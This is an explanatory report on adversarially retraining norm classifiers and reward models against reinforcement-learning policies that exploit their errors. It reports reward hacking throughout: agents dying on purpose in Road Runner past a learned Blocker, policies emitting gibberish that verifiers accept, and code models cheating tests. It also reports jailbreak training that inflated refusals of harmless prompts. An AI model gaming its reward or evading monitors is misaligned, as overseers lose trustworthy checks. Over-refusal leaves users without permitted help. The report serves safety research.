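# Adversarial retraining of norm classifiers against policies that search for loopholes

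## What is a norm classifier, and why do policies find its errors?

Adversarial retraining is a method for repairing a norm classifier, a learned detector of bad behaviour. Engineers train an agent against the classifier, look at the bad behaviour it missed, and teach it to recognise that behaviour. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. If the score covers only the task, the agent may learn to do the task rudely, dishonestly or dangerously. Designers can therefore add a norm classifier as a second model, which estimates how likely a state or action is to violate a norm, and lower the score when that estimate is high. But the classifier makes mistakes, and training against it tends to lead the agent towards them. Nobody appears to have published a test of repeated rounds of this repair on a classifier of social norms,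 so most of the evidence comes from related systems: learned safety overseers, success detectors in robotics, learned constraints and models of human preference.

### A clerk and a score

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, built a simulated post-office clerk that shows all the basic parts. At each step the clerk receives a description of the room, the objects in it and the items in its hands, which is called the state. It then picks an action from a list: walk somewhere, pick up a form, stamp it, help a customer, or ask a colleague something. The policy is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Stamping a form earns a small task reward, and finishing the job earns a larger one. The return is the total reward over one run of the job, usually with later rewards discounted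 by a factor γ slightly below one (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

Helping customers only lowers the task reward. Each time the clerk helps one, a randomly chosen form stops giving reward, to simulate lost work time. An agent trained on task reward alone learned not to help anyone.

### A classifier made from a comic strip

The clerk's norm classifier was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label for each sentence. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from the strips of 1995 to 2017, which reflect the norms of recent American childhood. They replaced the two names with pronouns, trained several models on half of the sentences and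 tested them on the rest. The best model, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. Twenty human participants agreed with the strip's labels 81.8% of the time. The model reads one sentence, without the text before it, and returns two numbers, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative".

How well this carries over to other text is less clear than the later paper suggests. Al Nahian and colleagues cite accuracies of up to 90% on the comic and of 83% and 85% on two other collections, without further training. But in the original study's tables, the best models without further training reached 74% on story plots from an old writers' manual and 73% on science-fiction summaries. They reached 84% and 87% only after training on labelled examples from those collections. The lower figures are the better guide here, since the classifier had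 no labelled examples from the clerk's world either.

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier in three text worlds. In one, a child gets ready for a team game. In another, a superhero must stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. The third is the post office. Crowdworkers wrote three phrasings of every action, and the classifier classified whichever phrasing the program picked at random.

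There are two broad ways to use the classifier's judgement. One is to include it in the reward, most simply by adding a normative reward to the task reward. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that such sums are hard to tune. The two reward-based agents they tested instead multiplied the task reward, one by the "normative" score and the other by the difference between the classifier's two scores. The second way is policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the classifier to re-rank the available actions before the agent chooses.

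The better method depended on the world. In the superhero world, the agent without a classifier learned the violent shortcut, the multiplying agents almost always took the peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent preferred that route but didn't always take it. In the post office, the multiplying agents almost never helped anyone. This is unsurprising, because they multiply task reward by approval, and helping earns no task reward, so the product is zero however high the approval. The policy-shaping agent did help, and ended with about 40% of the best task score observed.

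The classifier stayed frozen throughout, although its mistakes were visible. On average over the three phrasings, it rated both making fun of others (0.32 against 0.20) and shooting the robbers (0.32 against 0.29) as more normative than non-normative. These are missed violations, which are real violations that the classifier passes as acceptable. It also rated "go south" as more non-normative than normative (0.37 against 0.28). This is a false alarm, which is acceptable behaviour marked as a violation.

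### What the errors cost

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of such mistakes. They annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games by hand, which let them compare a learned morality classifier with perfect labels. Their immorality score adds up an agent's immoral actions in an episode, weighted by severity. An agent with no moral guidance scored 3.13.

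| Method | Learned classifier | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 0.13 |

Progress in the games barely differed between these agents. With policy shaping, perfect labels removed nearly all immoral actions, so most of the remaining 1.90 comes from the classifier's errors. The classifier scored only 63.4% on a hard test of everyday moral judgement. The comparison doesn't show which errors training steered the agent towards and which the agent would have run into anyway.

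The arrangement in those experiments is still in use. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ten text games with an "artificial conscience", a set of learned models that lower the estimated value of an action during training when they predict harm. Ethical violations, scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100, fell from 162 to 106, which is still slightly worse than random. The share of available points fell only from 29.7% to 27.7%.

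The same study shows why a single accuracy figure hides the balance between missed violations and false alarms. Mujtaba and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for use after training, with an average accuracy of 88.8% and an average recall (the share of real violations caught) of 89.6%. For killing, their data held about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with those average figures would miss about ten of the killings and raise more than 2,000 false alarms. The false alarms would mostly reduce the agent's task reward, but the missed killings could let the agent violate the norm, so Mujtaba and colleagues gave priority to recall.

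By 2026, researchers were also using learned judgements of this sort to train language-model agents that operate software tools. As a baseline for its own method, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward from a guard model, a classifier that detects unsafe responses. With one agent, average risk across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 26.0%, with a modest drop in tool-use performance. With another, training collapsed. The agent repeated text or stopped calling tools, and its tool-use score fell to zero. The reward depended on finishing a response that the guard classified as safe, and not on whether the response was useful. *NormGym* (2026) takes its labels from the simulated environment instead of a learned judge, which is possible only where somebody has already written the norms into the simulator.

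### When a violation pays

The usual way to join task reward and classifier is a penalised objective. Each action gets the score

r − λp

where r is the task reward, p is the classifier's estimate of the chance of a violation, and λ is the price of a certain violation in units of task reward. Reward sums for language-model agents often have a similar shape. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge model's preference for safer behaviour contributes up to three points, correct formatting up to two, and a penalty for length comes off the total.

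Now let x be a violation and let a be the best permitted option, that is, the acceptable action with the highest score. Training favours the violation when

r(x) − λp(x) > r(a) − λp(a)

which rearranges to

r(x) − r(a) > λ(p(x) − p(a)).

The left side is the violation's gain on the task, and the right side is its extra penalty. For behaviour that takes many steps, r and p are totals over the episode.

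Suppose the clerk can wait for a customer to finish with a form, for a reward of 6 and an estimated violation probability of 0.05, or snatch the form for a reward of 10. Let λ be 10. If the classifier gives snatching a violation probability of 0.9, snatching adds 4 in reward but 8.5 in penalty, so waiting scores higher. If the classifier gives snatching with a friendly greeting a probability of 0.2, the added penalty is only 1.5, so the friendly snatch scores higher. Snatching beats waiting whenever its estimated probability is below 0.45, even if the classifier still rates it as more likely to be a violation than waiting.

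The inequality also covers violations that the classifier catches but that still earn more than the best permitted option because λ is too low. Retraining the classifier doesn't prevent these. The games of Hendrycks and colleagues probably contain some, since a reward penalty of 0.5 still left an immorality score of 1.26 even with perfect labels. Retraining might fix loopholes in the strict sense, which are violations that the classifier misses and that earn more than the best permitted option.

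Raising λ is a simpler remedy, but it works only while p(x) is larger than p(a). In the superhero world, the classifier's average "non-normative" score was 0.289 for shooting the robbers and 0.294 for prompting them to surrender. With those numbers as p, no value of λ would make surrender the better choice for an agent in a hurry, and raising λ would slightly increase the advantage of shooting. (The multiplying agents mostly took the peaceful route anyway, since they met one phrasing at a time and also had the informant to deal with.) A false alarm can therefore also help to open a loophole, by raising p(a) and with it the penalty for good behaviour. A repair that collects only missed violations does not address these false alarms.

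The other common formulation replaces the fixed penalty weight with a limit. It maximises the expected return subject to the expected total of p over an episode staying at or below a budget d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, set out the standard version, in which the simulator supplies a measured cost instead of a predicted one. A common algorithm multiplies the cost by λ, raising λ when the average cost is over budget and lowering it when the average is under. The advantage of this formulation is that it sets an explicit boundary. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that in training for robot control, a reward that merely blends task and safety can keep favouring high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

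With a learned classifier, however, the limit applies to predicted violations. A missed violation adds almost nothing to the running total, so the agent appears to be within the limit and λ does not rise. An agent can also stay under the limit by doing very little, so a violation count means little without the task score. Tetteh and Fleming added scores from a frozen vision-language model to the training of simulated drivers, and on the hardest roads the rate of very high-cost episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the episodes had no cost and earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method.

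### Why good test scores do not protect the classifier

Test accuracy is an average over a collected set of examples, but a policy in training does not draw its behaviour from that set. If a classifier misses 1% of 1,000 possible violations, ten get through. If even one of those ten earns more reward than the best permitted option, a fully trained policy will choose it every time. The classifier's miss rate on the behaviour it sees will then have risen from 1% to 100% because the mix of cases has changed, even though the classifier is the same. An agent playing the video game Road Runner got past its learned overseer during training, a case this report discusses later.

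The clearest recent measurements come from models that judge whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, rather than from norm classifiers. When such a verifier accepts a wrong answer, it makes the same kind of error as a norm classifier that misses a violation. The mathematics literature calls this error a false positive because its positive class is "correct"; for a detector of violations, it is a false negative. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier, which raised its precision on ordinary test data from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then used it as part of the reward for training a policy. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the score from a trusted outside judge fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish, which the verifier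 accepted. The same training with the original verifier, which was less accurate on the test data, did not produce this collapse.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which flaw a policy will exploit first. The verifiers they measured had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on right and on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%, and policies still exploited several of them. What predicted the outcome was a product:

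exposure = how often the starting policy produces a pattern × how often the verifier wrongly accepts it.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. The pattern that the verifier accepted most often took over first in only six. Training can reinforce only what the policy tries and the verifier rewards, so a glaring error that the policy never finds stays harmless, while a milder one close to its usual behavior is rewarded repeatedly. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure what the policy tends to do. Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern with a hand-written rule in two runs, and another pattern took over with a delay of only 10 training steps in one and 20 in the other.

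This evidence has limits, some of them reassuring. The policy in that study was small and almost never produced the bad patterns unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them beforehand by fine-tuning. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. One verifier, of a type that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was never exploited. Huang and colleagues also found that type much harder to fool, and the Goofus and Gallant model likewise gives a direct verdict. However, a mathematics verifier can compare a response with the right answer, while a norm classifier must judge from a description alone, and descriptions are easy to vary. In the superhero world, one of the three sets of phrasings was enough to turn a mostly peaceful agent into one that mixed peaceful and violent actions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026)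 records a related case, in which an agent that looked for software defects raised its score by rewording alone, with no gain in the defects it identified.

### Terms from work on reward models

Much of the later evidence concerns reward models. A reward model learns to score outputs as people would, typically from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and developers use its score as the reward. A reward model often supplies the whole reward, while a norm classifier usually supplies a penalty alongside a task reward. Policies can search both for errors in the same way.

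Researchers need a more trusted score to compare with such a model's score to tell whether training against it has gone wrong. In simulations they use a gold reward, which stands in for true human judgement and which the policy never trains on. The outside judge served as the gold reward in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Overoptimisation is training that raises the learned score while the gold reward stalls or falls, as happened in that experiment after iteration 450.

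Researchers often track this against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of its starting point. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is the average, over outputs y that π produces, of

log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep a policy near its starting point, though Lyu and colleagues trained without any such term. This penalty gives weak protection against exploits that the starting policy already produces fairly often. If the starting policy gives an exploit one time in a thousand, a policy that gives it every time has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 with natural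 logarithms. If the starting policy gives the exploit one time in ten, the divergence is only 2.3.

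## How does one round of adversarial retraining work?

Adversarial retraining is meant to correct the classifier's errors. Keeping a policy close to its starting point limits how far it can go in search of loopholes, but it leaves those errors in place.

The general idea goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning. It starts from a mismatch between the learning system, which searches for any route to a high score, and the reward function, which is fixed and cannot respond. Under the name "adversarial reward functions", *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that explores the environment for scenarios that the learning system rates highly and a human rates low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in a sense that the paper calls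 subtle and doesn't explain. The paper also lists the opposite approach, which is to train a reward function in advance and freeze it, so that it can never be improved. The Goofus and Gallant classifier was frozen in this way.

The agenda gives no algorithm for a round of adversarial retraining and reports no experiment. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, and consider the kind of human labelling the agenda proposes too expensive. They built an automated loop that trains reward models adversarially over several rounds.

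### The loop

The loop starts with labelled examples, a norm classifier trained on them, a task reward r, a penalty weight λ and a cutoff, say 0.5. The classifier passes a behaviour if the estimated violation probability p is below the cutoff.

1. Train the policy to maximise the total of r − λp.
2. Run the trained policy. Keep the states and actions that earn a high task reward and that the classifier passes.
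3. Draw n of these at random and have a trusted labeller mark each one as a violation or as acceptable.
4. If the labeller finds no violation, stop. Stop also if the budget of rounds has run out.
5. Add the violations to the training data.
6. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
7. Go back to step 1.

The cases added in step 5 are counterexamples, meaning cases the classifier got wrong according to their labels. One round is one pass through steps 1 to 6. Only the first stopping condition counts as success, because if the loop stops when the budget runs out, the last policy may still be using a loophole.

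Step 1 has to run long enough for an exploit to take over. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues on judges of mathematics answers, this happened only after between 234 and 804 responses using the exploit had been rewarded. The time it took was roughly inversely proportional to the exploit's exposure, which is how often the starting policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A loophole with half the exposure therefore needs about twice the training, and a short run can end before the policy shows it. A successful exploit also crowds out other exploits. The 12 main runs with exploitation produced only 14 takeovers in total, so a round may yield just one kind of counterexample even if the classifier has many errors.

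The filter in step 2 saves labelling time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch game-playing agents and block forbidden moves, then trained a classifier to take over the blocking. In Pong, an untrained agent entered the forbidden area at the bottom of the screen about once in 166 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the person collected 120 violations in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to stay away, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. Without a filter, labelling the policy's behaviour becomes slow for the same reason once the policy mostly behaves well.

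*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a related filter. Every few training steps, a second language model reads a sample of the policy's outputs, concentrating on those that training is reinforcing, and proposes at most one new penalty. Each penalty is a written description of bad behaviour, so there is no classifier to retrain.

Step 3 matters because good behaviour can also earn a high reward and get past the classifier. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a "Hacker" policy to exploit a frozen reward model, and an "Auditor" to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Some high-scoring responses from such a Hacker are simply good, and marking them all as exploits would fill the data with wrong labels. Beigi and colleagues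 therefore kept a response as a counterexample only if this product was high:

(1 − C) × G

G measures how much higher the Hacker's response scores than the one people preferred for the same prompt. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the response people rejected to the one they preferred, and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. A response that scores well for the usual reasons has a C near 1 and is excluded.

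Bukharin and colleagues also used no human labels in training. They kept a response if the reward model under attack scored it above average and a second reward model disagreed strongly. This saves the cost of human labelling, but it can't catch an error that both reward models share. An automatic labeller for a norm classifier would likewise miss any error it shared with the classifier.

Retraining needs enough counterexamples to change the classifier, but not so many that they distort it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs per round, each containing an attack and an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Adding more made the resulting policies worse. They suspect that the attacks were too similar and that the model overfitted to them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that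 the strongest version of its training left a reward model with a higher loss on held-out data than a model without that training. Policies trained with the first model still did better, however, so held-out loss alone doesn't reliably show whether a round has helped. The outcome also depends on how much old data the engineers keep and whether they reset the policy.

The cutoff also needs tuning. Saunders and colleagues first set theirs very low, which blocked many harmless moves, then raised it until the agent could learn the game.

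The stopping rule in step 4 gives a limited guarantee. Let q be the true share of violations among the states that pass the filter. The chance of drawing n states without finding a violation is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at roughly q = 3/n. A sample of 300 with no violations is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1%. The bound also applies only to this policy in this environment after this much training.

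Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their attack no longer worked, which took two rounds. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) instead measured how long people needed to find an error, which can show improvement even while attacks still succeed. Contractors tried to get descriptions of injuries past a text classifier. The classifier was similar to a norm classifier, but it filtered a text generator's output instead of serving as a training penalty. Adversarial training raised the time per success from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The contractors still found errors, so a loop that ran until attacks failed would have continued.

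A round with no detected violations can also mean that the violations have become harder to recognise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls such loops "evaluator–policy co-evolution" and warns that the policy and evaluator may converge on a better-hidden form of exploitation.

### Two kinds of attacker

In the loop above, the task policy searches for the classifier's errors. This is convenient because engineers have to train that policy anyway, and the errors it finds are the ones that affect the current task. But it finds only the missed violations that increase its reward. A policy acting as a post-office clerk gets no reward for mocking a customer, so a classifier that fails to flag mockery could go through any number of rounds without being corrected.

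The alternative is a dedicated attacker, a separate policy whose purpose is to find the classifier's errors and not to do the task. Against a norm classifier, its score could be a slower and more trusted judge's estimate that an action is a violation, minus the classifier's own estimate p. The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained has a score of this shape:

R₁ − κR₂

Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and κ is a weight between 8 and 12. The attacker receives the combined score only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt; otherwise it receives a large penalty. In a simulation with a gold reward, removing that condition cut the attack's success rate from 93% to zero, presumably because the attacker then produced text that both models scored badly.

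Bukharin and colleagues compared this attacker with a task policy they had trained for three times the optimal duration. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred it to an ordinary response but human judges preferred the ordinary response.

| Reward model under attack | Over-trained task policy | Dedicated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
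| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The gap is large, though the samples were small, at 50 per method. It exists partly because the task policy is trained to get the highest score it can, while the attacker needs only an above-average score for a bad response. The attacker can therefore use flaws even when a good answer would score higher. It found that the first model rewarded responses that merely repeated the prompt, the second tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. In the simulation, the over-trained task policy often wrote good answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

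Some of the errors the attacker finds might never have affected a task policy, and correcting them uses up labels. But a missed violation that doesn't increase a policy's reward now may do so after the task or the environment changes. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this in a small navigation task. In training, the agent started in one corner of a map, next to its goal, and a trap lay near the opposite corner. Policies trained from that start rarely came near the trap, so a reward model trained on their behaviour never learned that it was unsafe. When the agent started on the trap's side of the map instead, it failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues' method generated imaginary behaviour anywhere on the map and asked a simulated user to label it. The resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state,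 and the agent stayed out of the trap. They designed the task to favour such a search, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other environments.

The two attackers can have similar objectives. The Hacker that Beigi and colleagues trained maximises the reward model's score r plus λ log(1 − p), minus a KL penalty, where p is the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is an exploit. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so apart from the KL penalty, this objective is nearly the r − λp of an ordinary task policy. The difference is mostly in how they use the Hacker. After the contest, they freeze the Auditor and train a fresh policy against it, expecting ordinary training to put less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did. This is one way to read the 2016 condition that the checking agent must be the stronger one.

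### A delivery robot

A small example shows what the basic loop does to good behaviour. A delivery robot can take one of five routes and chooses the one with the highest r − 10p. Route A follows the main road, B goes through a hospital ward, C crosses a private garden, D cuts through a cemetery, and E is a public footpath along the cemetery wall. Only A and E are permitted.

| Route | Task reward r | Initial p | Initial score | After first retraining | After second retraining |
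|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (permitted) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 (chosen) |
| B (violation) | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (violation) | 9 | 0.20 | 7.0 (chosen) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D (violation) | 8 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 5.0 (chosen) | −1.0 |
| E (permitted) | 7 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the first round the robot picks C. The labeller marks C as a violation, and retraining raises p(C) from 0.20 to 0.90. The robot now picks D, so the second round raises p(D) to 0.90 as well. But E looks a lot like D, so the classifier generalises and p(E) rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The robot then picks A. The labeller finds nothing wrong with A, and the loop stops.

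By the loop's standard this is a success, since no violation now scores higher than A. But the robot earns 5 when it could earn 7 without violating any norm. Route E, the permitted route with the highest task reward, scores only 1.0, and no counterexample can correct the classifier's false alarm on E. The robot never takes E, so step 2 never collects it. Even if the robot took E once by chance, the filter would discard it, because the classifier no longer passes it. And if a label for E arrived some other way, step 5 would discard it, because that step adds only violations.

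One label is enough to fix this. Suppose someone labels E acceptable, the engineers add that label to the data, and retraining lowers p(E) to 0.05. E's score rises to 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, and the robot switches from A to E.

The same label would have been useful earlier. E beats A only if p(E) is below 0.25, so the initial estimate of 0.40 was already too high, and the second retraining raised it further. With p(E) at 0.05 from the start, the robot would still have tried C first, at 7.0. Once C was corrected, it would have skipped D, which scores only 5.0, and chosen E. Correcting a false alarm can therefore close a loophole by giving the policy a better option. D would still have been a missed violation, though, and could have become a loophole if somebody closed the footpath.

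The label on E could also lower p(D), since generalisation can lower probabilities as well as raise them. If p(D) fell below 0.15, D would score more than 6.5 and the robot would go back to the cemetery. The counterexample for D therefore has to stay in the training data alongside the new label.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured a similar effect in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They studied language models' refusals rather than a norm classifier, but their training data were one-sided in the same way. They fine-tuned two models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, paired with safe responses. On one test set, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 2–3% for one model and from 20.1% to about 1% for the other. But refusals of harmless prompts that merely looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Fine-tuning on the same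 number of ordinary prompts raised those refusals by at most 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the one-sided data.

Gupta and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of harmless look-alikes paired with helpful responses. Refusals of such prompts fell to between 30% and 51% for the larger model and between 52% and 72% for the smaller one, but stayed well above where they had started. Successful jailbreaks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. One label is enough to fix the delivery example, which has only five routes and one false alarm. A real classifier may need many acceptable examples close to the violations it has just learned.

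Lending has long had the same imbalance between the two kinds of error. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that a model can therefore learn from wrongly accepted applicants when they default, but gets no evidence that it wrongly rejected someone. A missed violation is like a bad loan, and route E is like a rejected applicant who would have repaid.

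Before each decision, their remedy temporarily adds the applicant to the data as someone who repaid, retrains the model, and grants the loan if the model now predicts repayment. Among applicants whom the ordinary model would have rejected, this method was three to five times more likely to accept those who would repay than those who would not. With norms, trying out a doubtful case could mean committing the violation, so the remedy doesn't carry over directly. But a person with a map can label route E without the robot driving it, an option the bank lacks.

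## What happened when learned overseers were retrained after a failure?

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues described an early chance to repair a learned overseer after an agent playing the video game Road Runner had got past it. The overseer enforced rules they had made up for three Atari games, and these rules were far simpler than social norms. As well as lowering the reward, it blocked forbidden actions before they reached the game.

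### Three games and a Blocker

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked forbidden actions. Each blocked action was replaced with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a small image-recognition network, the Blocker, on those decisions. The Blocker oversaw the agent alone for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

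Atari games contain no real disasters, so the researchers chose something in each game to count as a "catastrophe". In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting your own defensive barriers. In Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote catches the player. Changing the action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the human overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

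Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A dedicated attacker would be a stronger test, because it would be rewarded for getting past the Blocker.

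Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising the agent without blocking its actions, which is how norm classifiers are usually used. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. They traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the zone stops receiving penalties there, and further training can undo what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a forbidden action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. When they switched learning off, attempts to enter the zone fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. Retraining a classifier can't prevent violations of this kind, because the classifier already recognises them.

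### The exploit in Road Runner

Agents that play Road Runner tend to discover that they can earn more points by dying. If the player dies at the right moment, the game makes it repeat part of the first level, where an agent that hasn't yet mastered the second level scores higher. Dying was a violation that raised the score, so it would become a loophole as soon as the agent found a death that the Blocker allowed.

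Deaths were rare early in training. The death rate spiked a few times, but the reward fell during those spikes, so these missed violations were not loopholes. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different exploits against an even earlier Blocker.

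To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it.

| Overseer | Deaths per frame | About one death in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

This is a large improvement for 20 minutes' work, but it is not evidence for adversarial retraining as the previous section described it. The researchers corrected human mistakes in the old data, partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label, and added no frames from the top right-hand corner. We don't know what counterexamples would have added. We also can't tell from the lower death rate whether the new Blocker recognised the corner exploit or later agents failed to find it. Saunders and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, bringing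 the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changed, which would have been much closer to the adversarial retraining loop.

Deaths did not reach zero either. At one death in 10,000 frames, another 16 million frames would contain about 1,600.

### A car that still hit the obstacle

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) added counterexamples to the training data of a network that judged whether a picture of a road contained a cow. The network was first trained on 1,000 images and reached 95% accuracy on test images. They then connected it to the brakes of a simulated car, and a search program varied an obstacle's orientation, sideways position and colour until it found arrangements that led to a collision. The car followed a fixed route and braked whenever the network detected an obstacle, so no policy was learning to exploit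 the network.

Dreossi and colleagues added counterexamples to the training images and retrained two versions of the network, penalising errors differently in each. Both reached about 92% accuracy on held-out images. With either version, the car still hit an obstacle in an adversarial arrangement, but at a lower speed, because the network detected the obstacle earlier and the car braked sooner. The researchers give no speeds, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

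The test may also have been weak. Dreossi and colleagues describe the added images as counterexamples from the search, but also as test images that the original network had misclassified. If the test set was the 20% of the data they held out, the original network's 95% accuracy means it misclassified only about ten images.

A related experiment in the same work shows how a repair can look better than it is when only the counterexamples are measured. Changing how strongly training punished confident mistakes raised accuracy on counterexamples from 11% to 89%. But accuracy on the original test images fell from 69% to about 50%, which is no better than chance if half of the images contain a cow.

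### Why the next violation costs more to find

The Road Runner repair reused old frames, and the braking experiment had no learning agent. A full loop needs fresh violations from a policy that has already learned to avoid most of them. Saunders and colleagues estimated the labelling time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per violation, and N is the number of violations the classifier needs to learn from. In Pong, t and N stayed at 0.8 seconds and 120, so the rise in ρ alone explains the increase from about four hours of labelling to 110 days. Faster labelling wouldn't help enough, since Saunders and colleagues estimate that people need at least about 0.1 seconds per observation.

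When a classifier is retrained repeatedly, the first counterexamples are quick to collect if the policy has found a loophole, because it uses the loophole over and over. Suppose a Road Runner classifier also needed 120 deaths, at 0.8 seconds per frame. With the failed Blocker, the agent died about once in 500 frames, so collecting 120 deaths would take about 13 hours. With the repaired Blocker, it would take 11 days. Each successful repair makes the remaining violations rarer, so collecting counterexamples for the next repair takes longer.

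Learning can also keep the agent away from whole regions where violations are possible. In Space Invaders, the agent began on the left. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and did not go under the other two for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to collect examples under those two barriers. They avoided this delay by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

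Work on real and simulated robots shows the same trend, although in these studies people were correcting the robot's policy. In *RaC* (2025), people had to intervene in fewer frames as the policies improved over the rounds. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation. This means less work for the operators, but also fewer examples of failure from each round.

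One way to lower ρ is to have a person commit the violations on purpose. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), users drove a car for a few minutes in a learned simulator, where visiting unsafe states did no harm. They then compared pairs of clips from those drives, and their answers trained a reward model. Because this one short session takes place before the agent acts, it can't supply the strange cases that only a trained policy would find, such as the corner in Road Runner.

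### Retraining on the agent's own behaviour

Frozen detectors still fail in much the same way as the first Blocker. *hacktrace* (2026) tested ways to penalize a code-writing model for cheating during training. One penalty used a simple text classifier. Over training steps 21 to 120, 5.6% of the solutions that passed the tests involved cheating, and the share rose to 46% when training continued to step 240. By then the classifier ranked a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one only 13–18% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the detector that *hacktrace* proposes, 1.5% of passing solutions involved cheating over the same steps, so the choice of detector matters as well as retraining.

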